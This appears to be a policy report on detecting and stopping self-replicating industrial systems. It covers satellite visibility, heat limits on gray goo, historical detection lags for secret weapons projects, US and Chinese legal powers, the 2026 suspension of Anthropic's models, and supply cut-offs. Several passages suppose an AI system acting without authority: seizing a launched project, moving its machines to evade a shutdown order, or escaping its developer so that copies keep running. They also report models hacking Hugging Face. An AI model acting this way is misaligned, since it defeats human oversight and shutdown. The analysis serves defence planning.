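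The same method works for smaller projects. A 10-megawatt station would need about 29,000 square metres of panels, 280 times the panel area of the Starlink satellite. It would be about six magnitudes brighter than the satellite and look like one of the brighter stars. On the ground, a 10-megawatt project could fit inside a rented building.

Splitting the station into many satellites would make each one fainter, and companies are proposing to build satellites this way. *Rings in the Sky* (Boley, Lawler and Rein, 2026) modelled the designs in recent applications to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). SpaceX's satellites would each have an area of about 800 square metres. The paper found that, without limits on brightness or numbers, people could at times see more satellites than stars.

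Anyone with a suitable camera can help watch satellites. *Systematic non-compliance of satellite megaconstellations with IAU brightness limits* (2026) reports the brightness of satellites at different altitudes, measured with cameras on the ground. Waste heat is also detectable. According to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026), the American Astronomical Society fears that heat from orbiting computers will interfere with infrared telescopes. Marcy notes that many satellites are still missing from catalogues, partly because armed forces launch some in secret. A few small machines might escape notice, but a growing industrial system would not.

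Observers would have much more trouble learning what the satellites were doing. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it, and every country must authorise and supervise its own companies' activities in space. Other governments may photograph the spacecraft but have no general right to inspect it.

A licence does not guarantee that anybody has examined a project's purpose closely. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that the FCC approved the company's plan on 25 November 2026. The decision covers certain radio links, mainly for backup and control, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. The FCC also said it had dismissed subjects outside its authority, such as environmental concerns, according to KIOS's *FCC says SpaceX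 can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026). A review of radio frequencies and space debris would not show whether a company was moving towards a self-replicating system.

Growth in orbit would also be slow at first. Until the system can mine and manufacture in space, rockets have to bring up every part, and governments with missile-warning satellites can detect each launch. A vacuum carries no heat away, so machines have to radiate it. Radiating 10 megawatts at room temperature takes at least 11,000 square metres of two-sided panels, which make the station larger and easier to see. SpaceX has warned investors that orbital data centres rely on "unproven" technologies, according to KSL's *US authorizes SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centers*.

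### On the Moon

The Moon has metal and silicon in its soil, so a factory there could make a larger share of its own parts than one in Earth orbit. But other countries could track the landing that started it, and a factory built to NASA's 1980 design would then double only every two years.

Cameras on spacecraft orbiting the Moon have photographed the equipment that the Apollo astronauts left behind, so they could also see a growing field of solar cells. The Outer Space Treaty requires countries to open their lunar stations, but not their satellites, to visits from other parties to the treaty. These visits are allowed on a reciprocal basis and with advance notice, though few governments could send anyone.

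A secret human group could hardly reach the Moon or build a large station in orbit, because it would need a launch company. An AI system acting without authorization would face the same problem, unless it took over a project that a state or company had already launched.

### Very small machines and their heat

A builder could also try to hide a project by making the machines microscopic. Nobody has built general-purpose replicating machines this small, but they are the subject of the most detailed calculation of how rapid growth makes a project detectable. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas, who had also worked on NASA's lunar factory, considered machines that turn plants and animals into copies of themselves, an idea better known as "gray goo".

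Freitas estimated that the smallest such machine would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed it down, its descendants could consume all life on Earth in about two hours. But building each kilogram of machinery would release about 100 megajoules of heat, and the planet can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer. The shortest possible time for the last doubling, in seconds, is

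*t* = *E* ÷ (2.8 × 10⁷ × *T*⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

Here *E* is the heat released during that doubling, in joules, and *T* is the Earth's average temperature in kelvins. The first term in the brackets is the heat the Earth radiates into space at that temperature, and the second is the heat it receives from the sun. The difference is the most heat the machines can release without warming the planet above *T*.

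For Freitas's machines, *E* is about 5 × 10²³ joules. To keep the Earth from warming by more than about 4°C, from 281 to 285 kelvins, the last doubling must take about 20 months. If the Earth warms to 300 kelvins, the last doubling can take only about four months, but the heat is much easier to notice. Freitas took 4°C as roughly the level at which climate measurements would reveal the machines at once. Slower growth might escape thermal monitoring but would take many years, and people could still find the machines by sampling soil, water and air.

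In a mailing-list message, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) objected that a malicious builder could scatter billions or trillions of seeds before any began to grow, which might leave no hot spots to detect. By the time the whole planet had warmed by 4°C, the machines would need to release only about 70 times more heat to bring it to the boiling point of water. That would take between six and seven doublings, or about ten minutes at 100 seconds each.

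Bradbury (2000) replied that the seeds could not grow evenly, because deserts, polar regions and oceans have too little biomass or energy. Fast growth would therefore concentrate in richer places and create hot spots after all. Bradbury added that a worldwide network of small instruments could look for chemical changes in air and water well before the planet warmed by 4°C. Finney (2000) answered that the richer places could still contain billions of seeds, far too many to destroy one by one, and that better instruments would give only minutes or perhaps an hour of extra warning, because the machines would have been undetectable shortly before.

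McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, objected that machines could kill living things without converting all of them into machinery, and so delay releasing most of the heat until the damage was done. He also doubted that detection was the hardest part, since early warning is often not enough to stop a wildfire or an invasion.

Bradbury's point about uneven growth weakens the claim that scattered seeds would leave no local signs, but it doesn't answer Finney's point about time. Freitas's own figures for airborne, solar-powered machines support Finney. The machines would block 1% of the sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after two days, leaving about 3.5 hours to respond. Freitas proposed preparing defences in advance.

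Factories double far more slowly, and a system that doubles annually would need six years for six doublings. But they face the same trade-off between speed and visibility. The power a system needs is roughly the energy to make a kilogram of machinery, multiplied by the system's mass and divided by its doubling time. NASA's 100-ton lunar seed would use 1.7 megawatts to produce its own weight in a year. A project with the same energy needs could stay below 10 megawatts with about 590 tons of machinery if it doubled every year, but only about 50 tons if it doubled every month.

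## How early have governments found large secret projects?

No government has yet had to look for a self-replicating industrial system, but governments have searched for one another's secret factories, reactors and missile sites since the 1940s. Eight well-known projects give some idea of how long detection takes. Among those that a foreign government recognised, the detection lag ranged from one to 16 years, with a median of three and a half.

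### Eight projects since 1943

In the table, "identified" is the date when a foreign government recognized what the project was. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, has two rows because both Germany and the Soviet Union had reason to look for it.

| Project | Construction began | First suspicion | Identified | Made public | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
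| Manhattan Project plants, by the Soviet Union | Early 1943 | 1941–42 | 1944 | August 1945 | About 1 year |
| Manhattan Project plants, by Germany | Early 1943 | Vague reports | Never | August 1945 | None: not found |
| Biopreparat, Soviet germ-weapons network | 1973 | By 1979 | October 1989 | 1992 | 16 years |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, Soviet Union | About 1979 | Mid-1983 | Mid-1983 | Mid-1983 | About 4 years |
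| Tarmiya uranium plant, Iraq | About 1987 | 1980s, of a bomb programme in general | Mid-1991 | July 1991 | About 4 years |
| Natanz uranium plant, Iran | About 2000 | Before August 2002 | 2002 | August 2002 | About 2 years |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | About 2001 | 2003–05 | Spring 2007 | April 2008 | About 6 years |
| Fordow uranium plant, Iran | About 2006 | 2006–07 | Early 2009 | September 2009 | About 3 years |
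| Missile silos near Yumen, China | Early 2020 | Not public | June 2021 at the latest | June 2021 | At most 1.3 years |

Many of these dates are approximate because intelligence agencies rarely publish exactly when they understood something, and officials may later want to seem to have known early.

The Soviet Union had early warning of the Manhattan Project. Its spies obtained Britain's secret report on the atomic bomb in 1941, before the Americans had begun building their plants. In 1944 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist helping to design one of these plants, described it to a Soviet courier. Germany had no such source and surrendered in May 1945 without having identified the project, which employed about 125,000 people at its peak.

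American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar only after about four years of construction. Analysts then recognised it quickly, because it looked like a radar they knew at Pechora, in northern Russia. A 1972 treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, and this one stood deep inside Siberia.

Intelligence agencies suspected that Iraq had a bomb programme and watched for purchases of centrifuge parts, but they missed that it was also separating uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had long since abandoned. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited regularly but saw only the sites that Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, a defector described the magnets, and inspectors photographed lorries carrying them out of a military camp.

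An Iranian exile group revealed Natanz in August 2002. American officials made Fordow public seven years later and said they had been watching it for several years. Outside researchers revealed the Chinese silos using commercial satellite images. They recognised the large inflatable covers over the building sites from their earlier study of a missile-training area. The American military replied that it had been warning of such a build-up all along, so its detection lag was probably shorter than the table shows.

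| Project | Size | First warning | What settled the question | Working by then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (Soviet search) | About 125,000 workers | Spies in Britain | Spies inside the project | Partly |
| Biopreparat | More than 40,000 workers | Anthrax outbreak near a military plant | A defector | Yes |
| Krasnoyarsk | Two buildings, the larger about 30 storeys high | Satellite | Likeness to a known radar | No |
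| Tarmiya | Room for about 90 magnetic separators | Purchases abroad | A defector, then inspectors | Partly |
| Natanz | Room for about 50,000 centrifuges | Not public | Satellite images, then inspectors | No |
| Al-Kibar | One reactor building | Meetings between North Korean and Syrian officials | Photographs from inside | No |
| Fordow | Room for about 3,000 centrifuges | Not public | Several secret sources | No |
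| Yumen | About 120 silos | Not public | Likeness to a known site | No |

The eight known lags are about 1, 1.3, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6 and 16 years, so the median is about three and a half years. Changing a single date moves the median very little. It falls to three years if work on Fordow began in 2007, as Iran says, and stays at three and a half if the Iraqi lag starts in 1982, when Iraq turned to magnets. Counting Germany's failed search as longer than all the others raises the median to four years.

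Five of the eight projects were not yet working when a foreign government identified them. The public often found out later, after about a year for al-Kibar and more than two years for Biopreparat. An estimate based only on news reports would therefore make governments look slower than they were.

### Al-Kibar, found before it worked

Syria started building a reactor near the Euphrates in about 2001, with North Korean help. It was a type well suited to making plutonium for bombs. The U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how American analysts found it. From 2001 they saw signs of contact between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrian officials. By 2003 they thought the contacts were probably nuclear, but did not know what the two countries were building or where. In 2005 they heard of a project in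 the Deir ez-Zor region of eastern Syria. They searched satellite images of the region and noticed a large, unidentified building in a remote canyon.

The building did not look like a reactor. It had no heavy electrical supply, large ventilation system or visible cooling equipment. Syria had put thin walls and a false roof around the reactor hall, hiding its resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Analysts looked through older satellite images for an earlier stage of construction, but the only good images showed the exterior already finished.

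Israel was slow to look in Syria because Iran had priority. According to INSS's *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria*, a special team considered whether any neighbouring country might have a secret nuclear programme, and suggested that Syria might be building a plutonium reactor near the Euphrates. Analysts spotted a suspicious building only afterwards. Even so, Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence who co-wrote the INSS paper, put Israel's knowledge of Syrian nuclear activity in 2006 at "5 or 6 out of 100", according to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026).

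Syria's security was good. The general in charge avoided electronic messages and sent sensitive plans by motorcycle courier in wax-sealed envelopes. A former director of a Syrian research centre told reporters that staff went to the site for particular technical jobs and learned nothing beyond their own specialities.

The breakthrough came in early March 2007. According to Makovsky's *The Silent Strike* (2012), agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, entered the Vienna home of the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. In less than an hour, they copied secret material from a computer there, including about three dozen photographs from inside the building. Some showed North Korean workers.

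American analysts still had to establish that the photographs were genuine and showed the building in the canyon. They matched windows, doors and holes in the walls with satellite images, and followed a ventilation duct from a room to the outside wall. The pattern of tubes in the top of the reactor matched the pattern at Yongbyon. They also considered innocent explanations. The building had no power lines to carry electricity away and was poorly suited to research, and the site lacked the fuel tanks of an oil-fired power station and the pipes of an irrigation scheme.

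Even then, analysts had high confidence that the Syrian building was a reactor but only low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found neither a plant for extracting plutonium nor any work on a warhead. A government that discovered a self-replicating industrial system might similarly be able to prove that a factory made machine tools, but not that its owner meant to keep doubling it.

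Syria finished the cooling-water pipeline and pump house in early August 2007. American officials believed the reactor could then start at any time, though weeks or months of testing were likely. Israel destroyed the reactor on 6 September. If the photographs arrived in March, more than nine-tenths of the construction time had passed before anyone outside the project was sure what was being built.

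Israeli intelligence chiefs disagree about whether this was a success. *Ex-Mossad chief* (Gross, 2018) reports that Tamir Pardo, a former head of Mossad, called the delay a "resounding intelligence failure" that agents had corrected by "pure luck". Pardo dated the find to mid-2006, several months earlier than Makovsky, but Ynetnews quotes him as saying that it came more than five years after construction began. Yadlin and his co-author reply that it would have been a failure only if Israel had found the reactor after it was running, or after Syria had a bomb. Their standard is more useful for assessing a response window, which depends on how much time is left. By that standard Israel succeeded, but with only about five months to spare.

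The public knew almost nothing at the time of the raid. In September 2007, Arms Control Wonk's *Did Israel Strike a Syrian Nuclear Facility?* (2007) answered "No". A month later, unnamed officials told reporters that the target was a partly built reactor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel hit Syrian reactor, report says* (2007). The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) officially confirmed this seven months after the raid. The IAEA, which had to rely on what member states gave it and on one visit to the cleared site, did not conclude until 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

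### Biopreparat, missed for 16 years

Biopreparat was a network of Soviet institutes and factories that developed biological weapons behind a front of civilian drug research. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces it to a top-secret order of 1971. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in April 1972, then set up and funded Biopreparat over the next two years. The treaty did not provide for inspections, so foreign governments had no routine way to look inside the laboratories.

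Ken Alibek, the network's deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, describes more than 40 sites in Russia and Kazakhstan in his memoir, *Biohazard*. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military institutes and plants and nearly 50 under civilian cover, including those of other ministries. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate of more than 40,000 workers, including 9,000 scientists.

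Each institute had several cover stories. Local people heard that it did civilian work, which made up about 15% of its activity. Staff with more access learned that it studied defences against germ weapons. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the weapons were for attack. At Vector, a large virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance, although one senior scientist later scoffed at the idea that the others had not guessed.

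Western governments did get a serious warning. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city and six villages. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times but never got an admission. The warning was also misleading, because it implicated the Ministry of Defence, which owned the plant, rather than Biopreparat. The Soviet authorities closed the production line and moved the work to a Biopreparat factory in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, which had 20,000-litre fermenters.

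In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. He revealed that the Soviet effort was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. The two governments raised this privately with Moscow in May 1990 and first visited Soviet sites in 1991. President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the treaty. Alibek defected later that year and supplied many more details.

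### Why Syria's reactor was easier to find

Both discoveries depended on somebody with inside knowledge. In Vienna an official had stored revealing photographs on his own computer, and in Paris a director decided to talk. During the Second World War, German intelligence also learned a good deal about an earlier Soviet germ-weapons programme by questioning captured soldiers who had worked in military facilities, according to Zilinskas, though some of what the soldiers said was wrong.

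Photographs of the reactor in Syria were conclusive evidence of its purpose because a reactor of that kind has few uses. A photograph of a Soviet fermenter would have been much weaker evidence, since the same tank can grow anthrax or produce an antibiotic.

Syria also needed foreign help. North Korean specialists had to travel and cargo had to cross borders, so analysts knew about the partnership years before they found the building. The Soviet Union had its own scientists, factories and test sites, so foreign agencies had far fewer dealings with other countries to watch.

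It probably also mattered that somebody in Israel had asked the right question before the evidence arrived. By contrast, agencies that had only centrifuges in mind missed a large plant in Iraq that worked differently. An analyst who has never considered a self-replicating industrial system might file its foundry, mine and robot plant as three unrelated businesses.

A large workforce does not guarantee a leak if few of the workers understand what they are doing. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that each person who knows enough has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of telling a government. If all 4,200 people at Vector knew, the chance of at least one report in a year would be about 98%. If only 30 knew, it would be about 3%.

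In most of these respects, a self-replicating industrial system would be more like Biopreparat than al-Kibar. Its equipment would look ordinary, and it would need fewer foreign suppliers as it made more of its own parts. But its growth would make it easier to see from above than a laboratory.

### Missing cases and false alarms

The list contains no project that was never detected and is still secret, so three and a half years is probably too low for large secret projects as a whole. Adding four undiscovered projects of similar importance to the eight lags and Germany's failed search would raise the median to six years. Adding eight would leave no median, since more than half the searches would have failed.

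Much about Syria's secret reactor project stayed hidden even after the reactor was discovered. When reporters asked in 2008 where its uranium fuel would have come from, American officials had no answer. By 2010 the IAEA was asking to visit three other sites that might be connected with the reactor, but Syria had stopped answering its letters on the subject in August 2009, according to NTI.

Syria told the IAEA about the undeclared site only after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, when the new government wrote to the agency on 17 July 2026. *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there. About 55 tonnes were in fuel rods, and Syria had made the reactor's fuel itself, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The IAEA also confirmed that Syria had built a fuel factory. The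 agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told reporters that the reactor "was almost completed", according to *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026).

Some governments had known part of this. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States had been closely watching a storage site called Site 99 for two years. Yet on 10 August 2026 American officials were still describing the hidden material as yellowcake, a powder refined from uranium ore, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. Inspectors found that it was metal only after a change of government and a visit, nearly 19 years after the air raid.

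The sample may also be biased the other way, because agencies have little reason to publicise a foreign project that they recognised in its first month and have watched ever since, while a project that surprises everyone becomes famous. Nobody outside the agencies can tell how many early detections are missing from the table.

These cases also leave out false alarms. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that the country had weapons of mass destruction. That mistake was still fresh when the Syrian photographs arrived, and President George W. Bush told his intelligence chiefs to be sure. An agency can detect projects sooner by accepting weaker evidence, but it will then accuse more innocent builders.

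### Other builders and newer satellites

All eight builders were states, so the table gives little evidence about the other three kinds of builder. A state can close roads, control its own records and threaten people who talk. But states also attract foreign spies, who may ignore a small company or private group.

Aum Shinrikyo, a private religious group in Japan, began building a factory for the nerve gas sarin at its compound near Mount Fuji in 1993. Police raided the compound in March 1995, two days after members released sarin on the Tokyo subway. Police had already found traces of sarin by-products in the soil nearby, and the group had killed people with the gas in another city nine months earlier. The government could search the compound whenever it had sufficient grounds, but it did so too late to prevent the subway attack.

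No comparable history exists for an AI system acting without authority. If a licensed company built the factory, its government would know about it from the start, so the lag would last until officials understood what the factory could do.

Satellite coverage has improved greatly since most of these cases. American analysts took about four years to find the Krasnoyarsk radar, while private researchers took about 16 months to find the silos near Yumen and about five months to find another Chinese silo field near Hami. Part of the difference is due to the targets, because rows of identical covers in an empty desert are unusually easy to recognise.

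Daily satellite images might have helped most at al-Kibar. For some time during construction, the reactor hall stood without its false roof and outer walls, and its shape resembled that of the reactor hall at Yongbyon. A modern archive of daily images would probably have recorded that stage, although someone would still have had to look at the right canyon. Better satellites would have done much less to expose Biopreparat, because its secret work took place inside ordinary-looking laboratories.

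### How growth would change the lag

None of these projects built copies of itself. Late discovery gave the builder of al-Kibar time to finish one reactor, whereas a self-replicating system could multiply during the same delay. If the hypothetical 1,000-tonne plant doubled every year, there would be about 11 plants after the median lag of three and a half years. The foreign government in the earlier example would then have six months before the number reached 16, the most it could halt. After six years, the lag for al-Kibar, there would be 64, the most the host government in that example could halt. After 16 years, the time it took to identify Biopreparat, there would be more than 65,000.

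The danger is smaller than these numbers imply in one respect, because a project becomes easier to see as it grows. At al-Kibar, analysts needed four or five years to find the building and another one or two to identify it. The search took so long partly because the target remained a single, modest-sized building. A project that doubled every year would be 16 to 32 times its original size after four or five years, and might well attract attention sooner.

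Growth would shorten the identification stage less reliably, because analysts could see the extra buildings without knowing what was inside them. The response-window table allows one year for identification. Analysts needed weeks to identify the Krasnoyarsk radar, which they could compare with a radar they already knew, but one or two years for al-Kibar and probably two or more for Fordow. They would have no earlier self-replicating system for comparison, so two years may be the safer assumption. For a project that doubles every six months, the extra year would cut the response window from four years to three, and the project would be four times as large when the government identified it.

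## Could law or cutting off supplies stop it?

A government that has recognised a self-replicating industrial system on its own territory can act against it without sending soldiers. It can revoke permits, freeze bank accounts, cut off the electricity, take over the site or stop deliveries of imported parts. These measures take anywhere from hours to years to work, and nearly all depend on somebody, such as an owner, a bank or a utility, obeying the government's orders.

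### Legal powers in the United States and China

No American law deals with factories that copy themselves, so officials would have to borrow powers written for other purposes.

| Measure | American legal power | How soon it can take effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or revoking permits | Local zoning and state pollution law | Weeks or months to revoke, usually after a hearing | Approved projects often keep their rights |
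| Ordering work to stop | Temporary restraining order from a court | Hours or days; up to 14 days at first if the judge has not heard the owner | A judge must see a likely breach of the law |
| Searching the site and arresting people | Criminal warrants | Hours | Fast growth is not a crime |
| Freezing money and trade | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The day the order is signed | The threat must come largely from abroad |
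| Holding imports at the border | Customs law | On arrival; officials normally have 30 days to decide | Does not touch domestic goods |
| Diverting materials to other users | Defense Production Act | Probably days or weeks | Nobody has used this power since the Cold War |
| Closing radio and wire networks | Section 606 of the Communications Act | Once the president issues a proclamation | For wire networks, only in war or under threat of war |
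| Taking ownership of the site | Declaration of Taking Act | When the government files the papers and deposits payment | Congress must have authorised the purchase |

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, is the broadest of these. Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that the Act, as written, lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. In theory, officials could use it to send a builder's steel and chips to somebody else. During the Covid pandemic, however, they used it to increase production of masks and ventilators, not to stop anyone from producing. The Act also expires unless Congress renews it, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025.

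Courts can undo a government seizure within weeks. In April 1952 President Truman took over most US steel mills overnight to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ended the takeover eight weeks later because Congress had not authorised it. If a builder kept control of its site during a dispute of that length, a project that doubled in size every year would grow by about 11%, and one that doubled every month would more than triple.

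Electricity is the quickest supply to cut, because a factory cannot store much of it. A utility can disconnect a large customer in minutes, and backup generators usually carry fuel for only a day or two. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to accept remote disconnection in a grid emergency. The equipment will therefore exist, but officials would still need a legal reason to use it on a factory that was paying its bills. Disconnection also would not work on a desert colony with its own solar panels.

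In China, officials can do most of this without a judge. Under State Council rules from 2005, the government keeps a catalogue of industries it wants to eliminate. Banks must stop lending to them, and power companies must stop supplying plants that miss the deadline to close. The Emergency Response Law lets local governments requisition property. The Cybersecurity Law allows temporary limits on communications in a particular area if the State Council approves. Before that law, the authorities cut Xinjiang off from most of the internet for ten months after riots in 2009.

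### Switching off Claude Fable 5

The fastest recent use of such powers against an AI company came in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of its more powerful Mythos 5 with extra guardrails for public use. Amazon reported a way around the guardrails. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

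At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from both models. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) puts the deadline at 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

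The letter was fast because it skipped the usual public rulemaking. Its most likely legal basis, according to an analysis in Just Security, is the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. Commerce had often used such letters to block sales of chip equipment to China, but it is doubtful that they can cover an AI model. An essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that the letter targeted the models themselves rather than particular dangerous outputs. When a foreigner uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, so there may be no export to control. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, according to War on the Rocks.

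The Commerce Department let about 100 approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, then lifted the whole order on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland (*US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*) report that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for future models. Gold (2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*) quotes the commerce secretary as saying that officials had spent two weeks analysing Fable 5 with the company. Officials had therefore done much of the technical work after issuing the order.

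The government's stated policy was a poor guide to what it would do once alarmed. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI that expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

A similar order could halt a factory whose robots depend on one company's hosted model. Feynman's machine shop, for example, would run most of its AI in a data centre elsewhere. But Anthropic's other models kept running after the June letter, and a builder could switch to one of those or to a competitor's. If the builder kept its own copy of a model on its own chips, no outside company could turn it off. Anthropic obeyed an order that it thought was wrong, and a licensed robot company would probably do the same. A secret group or an AI system acting without authority might instead move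 its machines as soon as a letter arrived.

### Local votes on data centres

Local governments can refuse a project before it starts, but they act more slowly. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and supported new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites an opposition group's estimate that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

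Accounts of what the voters approved differ. Capital B describes nearly all the measures as bans or halts to planned construction. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) has a similar headline but counts only about six places that voted to ban construction and stop all planned facilities. One Kansas measure is a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. National Law Review, which was advising developers, found that many measures apply only to data centres above a set size, typically 25 megawatts, or only for a short period, such as 180 days. State law also often protects projects that already have approval.

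These limits would do little to stop a self-replicating system. Most of them would not apply to a machine shop or a robot factory, because neither is a data centre. A site that did count as one could still draw 24 megawatts, more than twice the size at which monitoring first detects the project in the response-window table. The builder could then start another site in the next county. Binder likewise expects that if one state bans the robots, construction will move to a neighbouring state.

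### Proposals for blocking a model

Several proposals would give the federal government clearer power to stop dangerous AI. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm". The bill's sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had intended them to.

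In October, Politico revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An independent evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. No other agency could suspend the model.

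The company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, described a looser aim of letting a court block a model with dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi quotes this explanation and rejects the draft as too weak. The rival FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

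On 30 November Amodei proposed a limit that would apply without any finding of imminent danger. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile summary of his essay, says he wants a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already keeps each new frontier model out of such research for 14 days, except for safety work.

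None of these proposals is law. Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and in September one of its sponsors still hoped for a hearing in November. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes him calling the process "frustratingly slow". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the other sponsor was rewriting the bill by the end of November.

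The proposals also concern AI models, whereas a self-replicating system is mostly mines, furnaces and machine tools. A licensed factory that doubled every year would not put anyone at imminent risk of death, so Anthropic's draft would not cover it. An AI that had escaped its developer might pose that risk, but a court order to the developer would not shut down copies running elsewhere.

### Why imported parts matter so much

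Cutting off supplies is the main non-military measure that could work against a builder who ignores court orders. Its effect depends on closure, the extent to which the system makes its own parts. Suppliers have nothing to withhold from a system that makes all of them, but one that still needs imports, such as bearings, can grow only until its stocks run out.

A large stockpile can therefore buy the builder time. Suppose the hypothetical project has *N* plants when deliveries stop, and each new plant needs *p* tonnes of imported parts. To double *k* more times, the builder needs a stock of

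*S* = *p* × *N* × (2ᵏ − 1)

With eight plants and 95% closure, *p* is 50 tonnes. Three more doublings would bring the total to 64 plants, which the host government in the earlier example could only just halt. They would take 2,800 tonnes of imports, eight times what the builder had imported for all seven copies of the seed. Purchases on that scale might reveal the project.

At 99% closure, the same three doublings would take only 560 tonnes of parts, and 2,800 tonnes would be enough for 280 more plants. The parts would also be easier to smuggle, since the first copy of the seed would need only 10 tonnes, which fits in one shipping container. Raising closure from 95% to 99% makes an embargo much easier to survive, though the builder still depends on suppliers.

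### Which supplies governments could cut off

| Supply | Who makes it | Likely effect of a complete cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates their packaging | No new AI computing; existing chips keep working |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States | No new AI chips once stocks run out |
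| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns | ASML in the Netherlands | New advanced chip factories cannot open, but existing ones keep running |
| Precision bearings and gearboxes | Many firms, especially in Japan, Europe and China | Robots stop multiplying, if every supplier refuses |
| Steel, ordinary motors and older chips | Hundreds or thousands of firms | Almost impossible to enforce |

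Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply of advanced chips is narrow enough for governments to track every new AI chip from factory to data centre or, as a last resort, to halt production. They also think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would have to be so large and complex. A halt would cut off every customer to stop one builder, so a government looking for a single project would do better to track shipments.

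Their analysis leaves out ordinary graphics chips and general-purpose processors. A frontier AI model needs the best chips, but a robot arm that repeats one weld may not. A builder could also accept clumsier robots or slower machines to avoid a scarce part. Cutting off advanced chips therefore works best against a project that needs a lot of advanced AI to run it. Gearbox production also currently limits how many humanoid robots can be built, but factories can expand that production within a few years.

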